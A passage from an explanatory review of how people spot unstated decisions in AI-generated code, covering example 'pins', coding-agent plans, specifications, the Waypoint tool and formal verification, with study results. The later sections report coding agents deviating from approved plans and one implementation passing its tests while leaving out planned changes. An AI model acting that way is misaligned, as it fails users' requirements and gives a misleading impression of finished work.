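Mitsui then tested whether the models would follow the pins, using tasks on which each model would have made the opposite choice without the pin (10 for Claude and 11 for GPT-5.5). Each model wrote five programs per task with only the pin and five more with eleven unrelated rules added. All 210 programs gave the recorded result for the pinned input.

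This is less impressive than it sounds, because the instruction contained both the test input and its answer. The models also did what the user had chosen on inputs that the pin didn't mention, but an ordinary sentence with the same scope, such as "if the lengths differ, raise ValueError", worked equally well in all 19 combinations of task and model where Mitsui compared the two.

Vaguer sentences caused problems. One rule required an exception for invalid input without defining "invalid". In some programs, a model decided that two lists of different lengths were valid and returned `False`. The rule could also affect unrelated decisions. Another rule required a function to accept decimals, so that an input of 3.5 gave 29.75. When the instructions included both rules, Claude and GPT-5.5 rejected the decimal as invalid.

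Mitsui asked each model five times which existing rules conflicted with the one about decimals, and neither ever named the rule about invalid input. Running the function on 3.5 revealed the problem immediately. So the main advantage of a pin over a well-written sentence is that it can also be run as a test.

Nobody has measured how much work pins create for the user. Only 37 to 40 percent of the points for which the models produced an input concerned the decision Mitsui had planted, so a user would face other choices as well. Showing two results may also be too few. A third program could ignore the minus sign and return 33.51, which a user who saw only the first two results might not think of.

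### Plans from coding agents

Most people who use coding agents will see readable descriptions as plans. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the project and proposes changes before it edits any files. Tools for *spec-driven development*, such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro, produce a series of documents, typically a specification, a technical plan and a list of tasks. Agents usually draft them, and the developer reviews them.

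*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plan files in open-source projects most often contain implementation steps, the files to change and the tests to run. It found no plans that clarified requirements. A plan for the shop's program could list every file without mentioning refunded orders.

Specifications are supposed to cover what the program should do. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people who work from specifications and examined 266 active public projects. Nearly all of the specifications they sampled stated requirements. They estimate that 77.6 percent also contained implementation detail, such as function and file names, although the two most common tools tell users to leave it out. Readers have to pick out the decisions about behaviour from among these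 details.

A specification may also start from a very short request. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, found 27 prompts asking an agent to write a specification. Their median length was 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec". The students' specifications looked thorough, and 86 percent listed acceptance criteria. But if a student supplies only five words, the agent makes most of the decisions in the specification, though they are at least in plain language, where the student can find them.

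Some people find the unstated decisions when they read an agent's draft. One interviewee in Agarwal and colleagues' study reads the draft while asking "is that what I want?", and others said that drafting a specification with an agent had clarified their own intentions. Most interviewees also thought that specifications made agents more reliable, though they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models.

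### More to read

A plan reveals a hidden assumption only to someone who reads it. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners about plans from coding agents. Six of them skimmed plans, limited their reading time or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to check the result. One, who would read a page at most, had once skipped a section and later lost half an hour of work that reading it would have saved.

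Agarwal and colleagues found much the same in their interviews. Most interviewees who used these tools, rather than built them, read only parts of the specifications or had other agents review them. Those who read every word typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed specifications together.

Reading a plan takes effort, so it makes sense to skip it for a small change. When Zhou and colleagues asked whether LegoUI presented too much information, more than half of the participants disagreed, but several agreed. SimStep's designers warn that more diagrams, or more detailed ones, could overwhelm teachers.

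Felder and colleagues built a tool, also called Waypoint, to direct attention to the decisions that matter. It hides most of the technical detail until the reader asks for it. For each assumption, it shows whether the agent found evidence in the project, relied on an outside source, plans to test it or has no support for it. For unusual choices, it also shows the alternatives the agent rejected. Developers can comment on an assumption or reject it, but Waypoint treats any assumption they don't reject as accepted. This avoids the repeated confirmations that had led one interviewee to press Enter without reading, but it also lets through assumptions that nobody has read.

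Sixteen developers planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With Waypoint, more of the developers' requests concerned the program's behaviour and how to verify it, and fewer concerned how the plan was presented. The developers also reported more control with Waypoint but spent longer on the review. The researchers didn't plant any hidden assumptions, so the study can't show what share of such assumptions the developers would have found.

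An easier approach is to ask the agent to begin the plan with the decisions your request didn't settle, each with an example of the result. The shop owner could then read "A customer whose only order was refunded counts as inactive" without having to go through details about database tables. Aporia's yes-or-no questions serve a similar purpose. No one has tested whether people read such a list more carefully than a full plan.

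### Points the plan leaves out

When a model writes a plan from a request, it can overlook the same points it would have overlooked in the code. The plan may even make these gaps harder to notice, because a long, orderly document looks complete. One of Felder and colleagues' interviewees described a plan that a network restriction made impossible to carry out; the restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said some restrictions exist only "in someone's head".

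Waypoint has the agent reread its finished plan for assumptions it made without stating them, and list the sources it couldn't reach. This should help when restrictions are written down in a wiki. But the agent can't learn this way that the shop has trade customers who order every January if no file mentions them.

Mathematical proof doesn't remove this problem either. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the user confirms a precise but readable version of the request, and a program called a verifier then tries to prove that the generated code matches it. On 21 tasks in Ansible, a language for managing computers, the verifier proved 83 percent of the correct programs and identified 92 percent of the incorrect ones.

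Councilman and colleagues give "create a file at /some/path" as an example of a vague request. It leaves open what the file should contain, who should own it and who may read it. If the confirmed version also leaves these points open, many different programs match it, and the verifier can approve one that makes the file readable to everyone. They expect that a confirmed request will often permit more programs than the user would accept.

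A person can reduce the risk by thinking of a few cases before reading the plan. The shop owner might pick three real customers, decide who should get the discount, and then look for the rule in the plan that produces each answer. If the plan has no rule for one of them, the owner has found a decision that is still unsettled.

### Code that departs from the plan

Once the user has approved a plan, its decisions are part of the request, and code that ignores one of them fails to meet a requirement. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which the agents often deviated from their plans. Good plans helped the agents fix more issues, but agents with a poor plan did worse than agents with no plan.

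Felder and colleagues also had agents carry out the 32 plans from their own study and checked whether the code followed the requests that developers had added. The code followed 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. In Waypoint, the agent is supposed to attach a test result or other evidence to each criterion it can check. This may explain the difference, but the numbers are small and the requests differed between the two kinds of plan. One implementation passed its tests even though it left out planned changes.

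No study seems to have counted how often users compare the code with the plan. The developers in the Waypoint experiment never saw the code. Among the ten practitioners, one spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the code line by line, while another barely looked at the code after reading the plan. Nearly all of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees relied mainly on tests that agents had written, and only some also reviewed the code by hand. Such tests can miss an open decision, as more than two in five of Mitsui's generated test suites did.

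A plan can also become outdated after the code is finished. In Athena, changes that a developer makes to the finished code don't appear in the map of screens or the other descriptions. Agarwal and colleagues found that 81.5 percent of specification files had only one recorded commit, meaning that nobody had revised them after adding them. Some tools write a new file for every change, so an unrevised file isn't always a neglected one. But an agent that reads an old file may restore a rule that the user has abandoned.

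*The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) proposes a check that blocks a change from merging when the code and the specification no longer match. For a small program, saved tests can do part of this job. For example, a test that expects refunded orders to be excluded will fail if the agent later starts counting them as purchases. If the owner changes the rule on purpose, the test's expected result has to change too, or the agent may "fix" the program by restoring the old behaviour.
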